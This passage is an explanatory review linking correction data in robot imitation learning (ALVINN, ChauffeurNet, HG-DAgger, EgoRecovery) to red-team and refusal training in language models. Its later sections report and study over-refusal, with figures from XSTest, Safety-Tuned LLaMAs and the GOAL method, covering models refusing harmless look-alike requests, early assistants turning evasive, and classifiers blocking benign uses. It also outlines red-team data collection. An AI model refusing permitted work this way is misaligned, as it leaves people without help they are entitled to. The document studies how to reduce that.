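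The last column compares each policy's mix of steering angles with a human driver's, and a lower number means a closer match. HG-DAgger's mix was 21% closer than DAgger's. The measure ignores the order of the angles, so a car that weaves on a straight road could have the same mix as one that steers smoothly round bends. The figure is therefore consistent with Spencer and colleagues' result, in which a small car trained with HG-DAgger weaved.

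HG-DAgger's advantage over DAgger may also have little to do with which states it keeps. In simulation, DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human driver gave worse labels as the novice policy took more control.

### Artificial recoveries in ALVINN and ChauffeurNet

Driving researchers had the opposite problem long before HG-DAgger, because their recordings contained almost only ordinary driving. ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how it learned to drive from about five minutes of a person's driving.

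Pomerleau made artificial recoveries to make up for the lack of real ones, as NVIDIA's engineers later did. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and changed the steering label to match. Only one in 15 training images was an original camera view.

Repetition was a second problem. After a long straight stretch, the network could forget how to take bends and learn to steer straight ahead all the time. Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 examples and updated it after each new camera image:

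1. The program removed the 10 examples on which the network had the smallest errors, most of which would come from frequent situations such as straight road.
2. It removed 5 more at random.
3. It added the 15 new examples and trained the network once on the whole buffer.

The random removals protected the network from bad labels. If the driver briefly steered the wrong way, the network would keep making a large error on that example, and a rule based only on error would never remove it. Any method that selects the examples on which a policy makes the largest errors has this risk.

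In a second paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau also rotated the images and changed the rule for removing examples. Each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction. This balanced the data by action instead of by difficulty, so a long straight stretch couldn't push examples of bends out of the buffer.

ALVINN drove for up to half a mile on dirt tracks, cycle paths, suburban streets and a highway, although Pomerleau gives no error rates. Most of its training data consisted of recoveries, but this apparently didn't harm its ordinary driving. One likely reason is that the shifted images covered every distance from the middle of the road out to 1.75 metres, and the correct steering changed smoothly over that range. Corrections that begin only at the road's edge would miss most of it.

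In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used artificial recoveries more cautiously to train a Waymo driving network. They had about 60 days of recorded driving but found that imitation alone was not enough. At the midpoint of recorded paths, they shifted the car's position by up to half a metre along each axis and turned its heading by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path through the new point that returned to the original route.

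Bansal and colleagues gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network wouldn't learn a tendency to drive in a disturbed way. If half the examples were altered, they would contribute only 9% of the total weight. A low weight makes sense because some altered paths ran into other cars or left the road, which made them poor examples to copy. Separate penalties for collisions and leaving the road taught the network to avoid those outcomes.

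Bansal and colleagues tested five versions of the network in simulation. All five did well in simple situations, such as stopping at red lights and following a lane. They differed in a test with 20 variations in which the car started out of position on the approach to a bend. The version trained without altered examples never recovered. The other four, which were trained with them, recovered in at least half of the variations, and the best two recovered in all of them.

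The artificial recoveries did not visibly worsen ordinary driving, but every version passed the test, so it could have missed a small decline. In a more sensitive test, on 10,000 recorded examples of normal driving, the final version predicted the human driver's path less accurately than plain imitation did. The altered examples may not be the cause, because the final version also had the extra penalties and was trained without the imitation loss on a random half of its examples. Bansal and colleagues consider the final version a much better driver and conclude that accuracy on recordings can be misleading. None of the five versions gave the altered examples a weight other than a tenth, so the tests don't show whether that is the best choice.

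### Adding only critical states

Prakash and colleagues directly tested selecting difficult states, using a driving simulator with dense traffic. They first trained the policy on 10 hours of expert driving. In each round, the policy drove for about 15 hours while the expert labelled every state, but they kept only the states in which the policy's braking differed most from the expert's. This left about two hours of data in the first round and less in later rounds, as the policy improved.

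One version of the method added the critical states to all the data collected earlier. The other kept the dataset at 10 hours by deleting randomly chosen frames of the original expert driving to make room for them. The baseline, ordinary DAgger, added two hours of unselected driving per round. The table gives the percentage of test drives completed after rounds 1, 2 and 3.

| Method | Training conditions | New weather |
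|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 46, 46, 36 | 41, 39, 38 |
| Critical states added | 47, 50, 57 | 25, 47, 27 |
| Critical states added, size fixed at 10 hours | 47, 60, 58 | 26, 47, 54 |

By the third round, the two versions with critical states did about equally well in the training conditions, at 57% and 58%. In new weather, the fixed-size version completed 54% of drives, compared with 27% for the other. Prakash and colleagues conclude that adding critical states without limit made the policy overfit to the training conditions, and that controlling their proportion prevented this.

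The fixed-size version had less ordinary data, so this result doesn't show that ordinary data protects a policy. If each round added two hours, critical states would make up 6 of 16 hours in the growing dataset and 6 of 10 in the fixed one. The true shares were lower, but the fixed-size dataset still had the larger share. If anything, deleting some of the ordinary driving helped, though it isn't clear why, because the deletions changed both the size of the dataset and its balance. The new-weather scores for the growing dataset also jump from 25% to 47% and back to 27%, so the gap in round three may be partly due to luck.

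Prakash and colleagues argue that too much simple expert driving in the training data leads to compounding errors, while too many reactions to rare events can lead to unexpected behaviour such as excessive stopping.

*Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* describes one policy whose critical states were chosen as those in which it was most uncertain. The selected data contained a lot of braking and was poorly balanced across the other actions. The resulting policy was too cautious, braking excessively and often running out of time. It completed 39% of drives in the training conditions and 36% in new weather. A policy trained on states selected by errors in braking completed 50% and 57%, and its data was spread much more evenly over braking, turning and going straight.

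A policy can run out of time without being too cautious, because the benchmark's time limit assumes an average speed of 5 km/h along the shortest route and makes no allowance for red lights or blocked roads. An expert program completed more drives when it ignored traffic lights than when it obeyed them, even though it also had more collisions. In a new town with new weather, the best single policy from the fixed-size method failed mostly by running out of time, while a policy trained by imitation alone failed mostly by hitting other vehicles. Some of that lost time was spent properly waiting at red lights. A test of excessive stopping would have to count stops on clear roads, where there was no reason to stop.

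### Clean folds or difficult rescues

*Learning to Fold* describes a garment-folding robot trained on both ordinary and difficult states. For the real-robot final of the LeHome Challenge in June 2026, its developer fixed the share of each data source in every training batch.

| Source | Frames | Share of all frames | Share of each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' demonstrations | 187,135 | 14.8% | 60% |
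| Developer's own demonstrations and correction runs | 450,561 | 35.7% | 30% |
| Replays of successful simulated runs | 625,111 | 49.5% | 10% |

The organisers' demonstrations contained no recoveries, but they matched the conditions of the final most closely. The developer's own recordings came from a robot with different cameras and lighting, so the developer limited their share, and corrections made up less than 30% of the training.

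Within the correction runs, the developer gave the human's actions the most weight and the robot's actions far from any takeover a low weight. Their weight fell gradually to zero over the last five seconds before a takeover, so the exact moment when the mistake began matters less than it does with Sirius's fixed window.

The corrections were also slow, because folding with the robot operated by hand took about twice as long as in the organisers' demonstrations. The policy predicts how far to move in each step, so slow corrections could have taught it to move slowly in ordinary states too. The developer therefore doubled the speed of the corrections before training.

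The robot came second, with 865 points to the winner's 895. The developer considers short human interventions an efficient way to make a policy more robust. But the starting positions in the final were mostly easier than the developer had expected, which raised the suspicion that practising clean folds would have earned a higher score.

As the developer says, this was not a controlled experiment, because nobody trained a second robot on a different mix of data. A unit error also distorted most of the real-robot data until two days before the deadline. The suspicion is still plausible, because correction data is most useful when the robot will often be near failure, and it apparently was not often near failure in the final.

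The earlier simulation round suggests how well a policy can perform without recovering from mistakes. Corrections had helped little there, and the developer relied on reinforcement learning to improve first attempts. The policy won with a success rate of 79.6%, although it usually failed once it made a serious mistake. If it never recovered, it would have got into trouble in about 20% of its runs.

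### Tests that separate ordinary and recovery performance

Few recent studies measure both kinds of performance. Only two clear examples from 2025 and 2026 have turned up, though there may be others. One tests existing policies and doesn't examine the effect of training on corrections.

That study, *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), collected 2,000 simulated situations in which a robot had gone wrong but could still finish its task, for example after losing its grip or approaching the wrong object. Most came from policies' own runs, some with random disturbances added, and people created the rest by remote control. To test a policy, the simulator replays the recorded actions up to the point of trouble. The policy then takes over with the original instruction and the full time allowance.

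All six policies tested on each of two simulated platforms did worse when they started in trouble than when they started from the usual positions. The table shows three of the six policies from one platform.

| Policy | Success from ordinary starts | Success from recovery starts |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |

The ranking of these three policies from ordinary starts is the reverse of their ranking from recovery starts, so an engineer who looked only at the first column would choose the policy that recovers least often.

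The size of the drop is less informative, because it depends on how Li and colleagues chose the situations. They kept only those from which a group of four policies had recovered in 10% to 90% of trials. Easier or harder situations would have given different rates.

A policy may also do well in a test that uses other policies' mistakes and still be poor at recovering from its own. On the other platform, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the situations they had got into themselves, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58% to 70% of them. Li and colleagues had left out cases in which the first policy corrected itself, which somewhat exaggerates the difference.

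They also trained a second network on other policies' recoveries, to take over for 30 steps when a policy was in trouble. It raised π0.5's recovery rate from 64.4% to 71.2%. Restarting π0.5 from 30 steps earlier instead, with no new training, raised the rate to 74.0%. These tests used only the recovery situations, so they don't show what would happen if the second network took over by mistake during an ordinary run.

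The other study, *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), does compare training with and without recoveries. It trained real robots on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary robot demonstrations per task. Some also learned from 50 robot recoveries, in which a person set up a failure, then operated the robot to fix it and finish the task. Others also learned from recordings of people doing the tasks with their own hands, either normally or starting from a failure. The table gives average success over 80 runs from each kind of start.

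| Added to the 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | Ordinary starts | Failure starts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 ordinary human recordings | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 ordinary human recordings | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, used with a gate | 80.0% | 85.0% |

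With robot recoveries added to its training data, the policy succeeded in 45 of 80 runs from ordinary starts, up from 30 of 80 without them, a difference unlikely to be chance. But the recoveries also doubled the number of robot demonstrations, and each one ended with a stretch of ordinary work. The main comparison has no policy trained on 100 ordinary robot demonstrations, so it can't show whether recoveries improved ordinary performance more than the same amount of extra ordinary data would have.

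The human recordings allow a fairer comparison, because there were 300 of each kind. With the robot recoveries already in the data, adding human recoveries gave 71.2% success from ordinary starts, and adding ordinary human recordings gave 63.8%. Without the robot recoveries, human recoveries gave 42.5% and ordinary recordings gave 45.0%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. More ordinary recordings seemed to help in ordinary states. When Ge and colleagues increased the number of ordinary recordings from 200 to 800 and kept the robot data unchanged, success from ordinary starts rose from 55.0% to 73.8%.

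The last policy succeeded more often from failure starts (85%) than from ordinary starts (80%). With these rates, the formula $p = (1-S)/(1-r)$ gives 133% as the share of runs in which the policy got into trouble, which is impossible. Either the staged failures were easier than the trouble the robot got into by itself, or they began partway through the task, with less left to do. These results are good for comparing policies, but they can't be used to estimate how often a policy makes mistakes.

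The gate in the last row is Ge and colleagues' way of keeping recoveries from affecting ordinary behaviour. One part of the network estimates the probability $p_t$ that the robot needs to recover. Another part predicts a short description $c_t$ of the correction, covering how large it should be and how it should unfold over time. The network then adjusts its internal features $H_t$ before it chooses a movement:

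$$\tilde{H}_t = H_t + p_t\,\big(H_t \odot \Gamma(c_t) + B(c_t)\big).$$

$\Gamma$ and $B$ are learned functions that turn the description into changes of scale and offset, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. When $p_t$ is close to zero, the features stay the same, and the robot acts as it would without the correction.

When Ge and colleagues kept the gate fully open at all times, success from ordinary starts fell from 80% to 70%. The difference is eight runs in 80, so it could be chance, but it's what one would expect if the policy were using recovery behaviour in ordinary states. In another test they kept the gate and set the description $c_t$ to zero. Success from failure starts fell from 85% to 65%, and success from ordinary starts stayed at 80%.

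## Does training on red-team and refusal data skew language models in the same way?

Developers of language models also collect training data by looking for failures. In *red teaming*, people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave, for example by helping to plan a burglary. The developers then train the model to respond better to such prompts, often by refusing. The risk is *over-refusal*, in which the model refuses a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one.

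### Collecting red-team data

The AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its models, as Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. In each attack, a worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the assistant produced two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The published dataset contains 38,961 attacks. In automated red teaming, a second language model writes the attacks instead.

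The workers' choices serve to train a *preference model*, a network that gives each reply a score $r$. It predicts that people will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}.$$

Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring replies. These steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simpler method is to write a good reply to each attack and train the model to copy it, which is behaviour cloning with text.

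The parts of the robot case have rough counterparts here:

| | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the sensors show | The conversation so far |
| Action | A movement | A reply |
| Gate | The overseer takes over when failure is near | The red team looks for prompts that cause harmful replies |
| Correction | The overseer's movements | A better reply, often a refusal |
| Ordinary state | One in which nobody would step in | A harmless request |

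The gate has the weakest parallel in red-teaming. A robot's overseer can only pick from the states the robot reaches, but a red team writes its own prompts, so a type of attack can be common in the data even if real users rarely try it. In Ganguli and colleagues' dataset, about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so a few people's ideas about misuse strongly influence the data. The dataset also includes failed attacks, whereas HG-DAgger discards stretches where nothing went wrong. But a failed attack is usually still a harmful request, so it doesn't show how to treat a harmless one.

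The corrections also differ, because the right way to steer a car depends on where the car is, while one short refusal works for almost any harmful prompt. And when a model answers a single prompt, its mistakes don't carry it into new states, so the main reason for collecting corrections in robotics mostly doesn't apply.

### Why Anthropic's early models became evasive

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected ordinary data and red-team data separately. For the ordinary data, workers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful reply. For the red-team data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The first batch contained about 44,000 ordinary comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons.

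Preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness data or red-team data did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model trained mainly on red-team data would therefore tend to score the less helpful of two replies higher, which is a serious fault in ordinary states. Training on both kinds fixed this, and larger preference models were less sensitive to the proportions. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also compares assistants trained only on helpfulness data with assistants trained on both kinds, and describes the latter as significantly more harmless.

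Even so, many of the early assistants overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, such as by recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues give two reasons for this.

Refusing takes much less skill than being helpful. A model only has to recognise harmful requests, and a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. By the end of training, the assistant's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range.

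The second reason is that the workers always picked the more harmful reply, so red-team conversations became more harmful as they went on. After the first turn, the data contained almost no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the harm and tries to talk the person out of it. HG-DAgger has the opposite gap, because it records the right action but not the mistake.

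Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also recommend asking workers to choose the best reply instead of the worst.

This is the developers' own diagnosis, and they didn't test the two causes separately. One result from Ganguli and colleagues supports the first cause. They built a version of the assistant that wrote 16 replies and kept those the preference model scored highest. This version was the hardest to attack, but it tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Since nobody had retrained the language model itself, the evasiveness must have come from the scores.

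### Varying the number of refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of varying the amount of safety data. They took 2,000 questions from Ganguli and colleagues' dataset and used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn them into instructions and write safe replies, most of them refusals. They then fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 general instructions plus between 0 and 2,000 of these safety examples.

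Without any safety examples in its training data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2% to 5% of the data, made it much less harmful. With 2,000 examples, or 9%, it also gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The exact rate is uncertain with only 50 prompts, but overcautious replies became more common as the number of safety examples increased.

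General performance hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred the LLaMA model's replies 30% of the time without safety examples and 33% with 2,000. Standard benchmarks would not have shown the damage. The ordinary data, which made up 91% of the mixture, apparently preserved the model's responses to ordinary requests but not to the harmless requests that most resembled harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few of these look-alikes.

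To measure harm, Bianchi and colleagues first trained a scoring model on red-team conversations alone. It rated many helpful replies to harmless instructions as harmful. After they added 2,000 ordinary examples, labelled as harmless, it gave such replies low harm scores. Like the steering policy trained only on data from the edge of the lane, the first scoring model had no ordinary examples to learn from.

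The wording of the safety examples also mattered. A model trained on examples phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on examples phrased as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house. The models had evidently learned to refuse based partly on how a request was phrased.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test for over-refusal, and Bianchi and colleagues took their 50 prompts from an early version. The test has 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("a can of coke"), figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, historical events and private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are harmful and differ from the harmless ones by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to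 "kill a person". The harmful questions identify models that answer everything, since such a model would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

Röttger and colleagues read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects but also answers. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused |
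|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violent words in safe contexts and partly refused the other. It usually identified the question as being about a game but refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that the model reacts to particular words instead of the whole question. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful prompts in Meta's safety training data for Llama 2, but they couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the data.

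Training data can't be the whole explanation, since removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38% to 14% without any retraining. GPT-4's results show that a model can refuse nearly all of the harmful questions and still answer most of the harmless ones. Almost all of the harmless questions it fully refused were about fictional characters' private details.

### How refusals could spread to harmless requests

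Bianchi and colleagues' explanation suggests adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful replies, to the training data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why a model may still refuse such prompts after training on correctly labelled ones. Their answer concerns the *gradient* of an example's loss, which is the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights the opposite way.

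Gradients that point in similar directions add up, while unrelated ones mostly don't. If $n$ gradients have length 1 and each pair has cosine similarity $c$, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,c}.$$

For 200 gradients, that is about 14 if they are unrelated and about 142 if $c$ is 0.5. Refusals use similar words whatever the prompt, so their gradients are likely to be similar, while helpful replies to different questions have little in common.

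Chen and colleagues measured this in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They computed a gradient for each of 200 examples and found the ten directions that captured most of the total squared length, which they call energy. To see how much of this came from the wording of refusals, they also paired harmless prompts with the same refusals.

| Prompt and reply | Energy in top ten directions | After subtracting the average gradient |
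|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refusal | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless prompt, refusal | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless prompt, helpful reply | 29% | 24% |

Shared wording therefore explains part of the concentration. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to pairing harmful prompts with refusals. They didn't test harmful prompts with helpful replies, so the rest may instead come from similarity among the harmful prompts.

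Gradients from harmful examples had little similarity to those from clearly harmless examples, but considerably more to those from harmless look-alikes. This fits Bianchi and colleagues' finding that training on refusals left general performance intact but worsened replies to look-alikes.

### The refusal margin

For a harmless look-alike $x_i$, let $y_i$ be the correct, helpful reply and $y_i'$ a refusal. Chen and colleagues compare the two replies through a refusal margin, the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods:

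$$m_i(\theta) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i' \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A positive margin means that the model gives the refusal a higher likelihood.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for the helpful reply and $g_i'$ the gradient for the refusal. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the harmful examples, whose correct replies are refusals. A small training step on the harmful examples, of size $\eta$, changes the margin by approximately

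$$m_i(\theta - \eta \bar g) - m_i(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle g_i' - g_i,\; \bar g\rangle .$$

So the margin rises if $\bar g$ is more closely aligned with the refusal gradient than with the helpful one. The look-alike then moves towards refusal, even though the step used only correctly labelled harmful prompts.

To connect this with the ten main directions, let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of a gradient lying in them. The change splits into $\eta(A_i + R_i)$, with

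$$A_i = \langle P(g_i' - g_i),\, P\bar g\rangle, \qquad R_i = \langle (I-P)(g_i' - g_i),\, (I-P)\bar g\rangle .$$

$A_i$ is the contribution from inside the ten directions, and $R_i$ is the contribution from outside them. If $A_i > |R_i|$, a small enough step is certain to raise the margin. This condition isn't necessary, since the margin also rises when both terms are positive and $R_i$ is larger.

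Chen and colleagues tested three models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families at five points during training. The condition held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the 200 look-alikes kept out of training, so the push towards refusal is common.

The evidence that it comes mainly from ten directions is weaker. Those directions contained 82% to 89% of the energy of $\bar g$, and Chen and colleagues conclude that $R_i$ should be relatively small. But the median ratio of $A_i$ to $|R_i|$ was only 1.16 to 1.25. If $A_i$ is 1.2, the total is 2.2 when $R_i$ is 1 and 0.2 when $R_i$ is −1, so the part outside those directions still matters a lot. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the margin was also modest, at 0.24 to 0.37.

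### Do correct labels overcome the push?

A real training step also includes the look-alikes with their helpful replies, which push the other way. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and on 200 clearly harmless prompts and 100 look-alikes paired with helpful replies. The table shows the average refusal margin on new look-alikes. The last column gives the results with an added projection step, explained below.

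| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.187 | −0.086 | −0.141 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.215 | −0.093 | −0.118 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.159 | −0.081 | −0.113 |

On average, correct labels were enough to reverse the preference for refusal. They accounted for 83% to 92% of the total fall in the margin.

Harmless look-alikes in the training data didn't always improve behaviour, however. Of the 100 used, 50 came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Gemma-7B-it refused 37.8% of the remaining OR-Bench-Hard prompts before fine-tuning and 41.9% afterwards. The average across five training runs with different random seeds was nearly the same, so the increase probably isn't due to chance in a single run. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that refusals in the training data can outweigh correctly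 labelled look-alikes.

### GOAL

Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, changes ordinary fine-tuning in three steps:

1. Before training, it computes the gradients of the harmful examples and finds their ten main directions.
2. During training, it removes the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies in those directions, so that $g_i$ becomes $g_i - Pg_i$. It leaves all other gradients alone.
3. It adds a loss that pushes the network's internal representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart.

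Step 2 seems odd at first, because it discards part of the training signal for the helpful reply and leaves the push from the harmful examples in place. It makes sense when

$$\langle Pg_i',\, Pg_i\rangle > \lVert Pg_i\rVert^2 .$$

In that case, the discarded part of the step would have raised the refusal's likelihood more than the helpful reply's. The condition held for 69.5% to 76.1% of the look-alikes.

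The reason for step 3 is that the distinction between the two kinds of prompt fades in the network's later layers. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Given one harmful prompt and one look-alike, it ranked them correctly about 86% of the time at layer 13 but only 68% at layer 29.

The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that two models refused, as judged by GPT-5.1. The training data included look-alikes from the first three tests but not from the last two. "Tuned" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

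| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Tuned | GOAL | Qwen3-8B | Tuned | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 20.0 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 73.5 | 34.0 | 23.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| PHTest | 45.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| OKTest | 24.0 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| CoCoNot | 28.0 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

On the Llama model, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on only 500 examples, which is encouraging for remedies that work through the data. GOAL reduced refusals further on every test. Human judges also rated 76.0% of its replies to 200 look-alikes as helpful and correct, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

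Safety changed little. On 516 harmful prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe replies 0.2% of the time at first, 2.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% with GOAL. Qwen3-8B's rate stayed below 0.5%.

Reducing the weight of the harmful examples was a poor substitute, because the training that makes the model refuse harmless look-alikes also keeps it safe. When Chen and colleagues halved the weight in ordinary fine-tuning of the Llama model, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell only from 34.0% to 31.4%, while unsafe replies to the 516 harmful prompts rose from 2.1% to 12.2%.

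One control experiment casts some doubt on the explanation for GOAL's success. Chen and colleagues repeated step 2 with ten random directions, without step 3, and refusals on XSTest rose from 10.2% to 15.1%. The trained part of the network has over a million weights, so ten random directions should contain almost none of any gradient, and removing them should make almost no difference. Yet the increase is much larger than the usual variation between training runs. Using only the harmful directions lowered refusals to 8.0%, a smaller change than this unexplained increase. GOAL's full results are consistent across models and random seeds, but it isn't certain that they come from the mechanism Chen and colleagues propose.

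### Current rates of over-refusal

Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B refused 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 16% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, while Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 20% and 74%. These rates suggest that over-refusal has become much less common since 2023, although the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Qwen3-8B is also a small open model from 2025, well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

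Models refuse more often on these tests than they will in ordinary use, because the tests consist of the hardest harmless prompts. If 1% of harmless requests resembled the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a model that refused 16% of those and no others would refuse 0.16% of all harmless requests.

Developers' own reports from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates for its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

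Some products use *classifiers*, separate programs that block or redirect requests that look dangerous, so a refusal may not come from the language model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports independent tests of Claude Fable 5. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, an older model answered in its place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures probably reflect the classifiers more than the model's refusal training, so they can't be compared with the rates for Llama and Qwen.

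A classifier can have the same skew as a language model if its training data lacks harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues' scoring model had this skew when it was trained without ordinary examples. A classifier can also be strict by design. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers because the model is more capable at cyberattacks, and accepts that they will block some harmless uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

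## How is over-refusal reduced without losing needed refusals?

A remedy for over-refusal must be judged by both how many harmless requests the model now answers and how many harmful ones it still refuses. It is hard to improve one without worsening the other. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 harmful political prompts paired with refusals, and no harmless prompts. The model's average rate of unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, but it also refused 74% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 2%.

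Most remedies add harmless prompts with helpful replies to the training data, and they differ in which prompts they add. Other remedies change what counts as a good reply.

### Harmless prompts made from harmful ones

Ordinary harmless prompts are the easiest to find, for example in Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and replies. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that these prompts are too unlike the harmful ones to reduce over-refusal much. Suppose a training prompt politely asks for help making a fake testimonial video. The fraud is the reason to refuse, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model may also learn to refuse other prompts that contain the harmless parts, such as the polite request or the plan to make a video. Xue and colleagues call these parts *refusal triggers*.

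They extract the triggers from the harmful training prompts with the help of GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful prompt.
2. It rewrites the prompt, keeping those events and changing only what is needed to remove the harm.
3. The researchers give the rewritten prompt to GPT-4o as an ordinary request. If GPT-4o doesn't answer it, they repeat the extraction with a different random seed.

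For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents becomes a question about how to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. The rewritten prompts, paired with helpful replies, become the harmless part of the training data. The check in step 3 keeps harmful prompts out, but it may also remove some of the most useful examples, because GPT-4o can refuse harmless prompts too.

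Xue and colleagues first tested whether training on refusals makes a model refuse these prompts. They used a version of Llama 3 that no longer refuses much, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j),$$

where each $x_h$ is a harmful prompt with a refusal $y_r$, each $x_b$ is a harmless prompt with a helpful answer $y_a$, and $\ell$ is the usual loss for copying a reply. The model refused 3.6% of the triggers before training. It refused all of them after training on refusals alone ($\alpha = 1$), and 71% when each harmless example had four times the weight of a refusal ($\alpha = 0.2$). With the same weights, it refused only 45% of looser rewrites that left out some of the original details. The closer a harmless prompt was to the harmful training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

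They then trained the model on refusals plus either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or 248 examples made from triggers. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused, except in the last two rows, which give the share of harmful prompts that it did not refuse.

| Test | Before | With Alpaca | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogue (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
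| School maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
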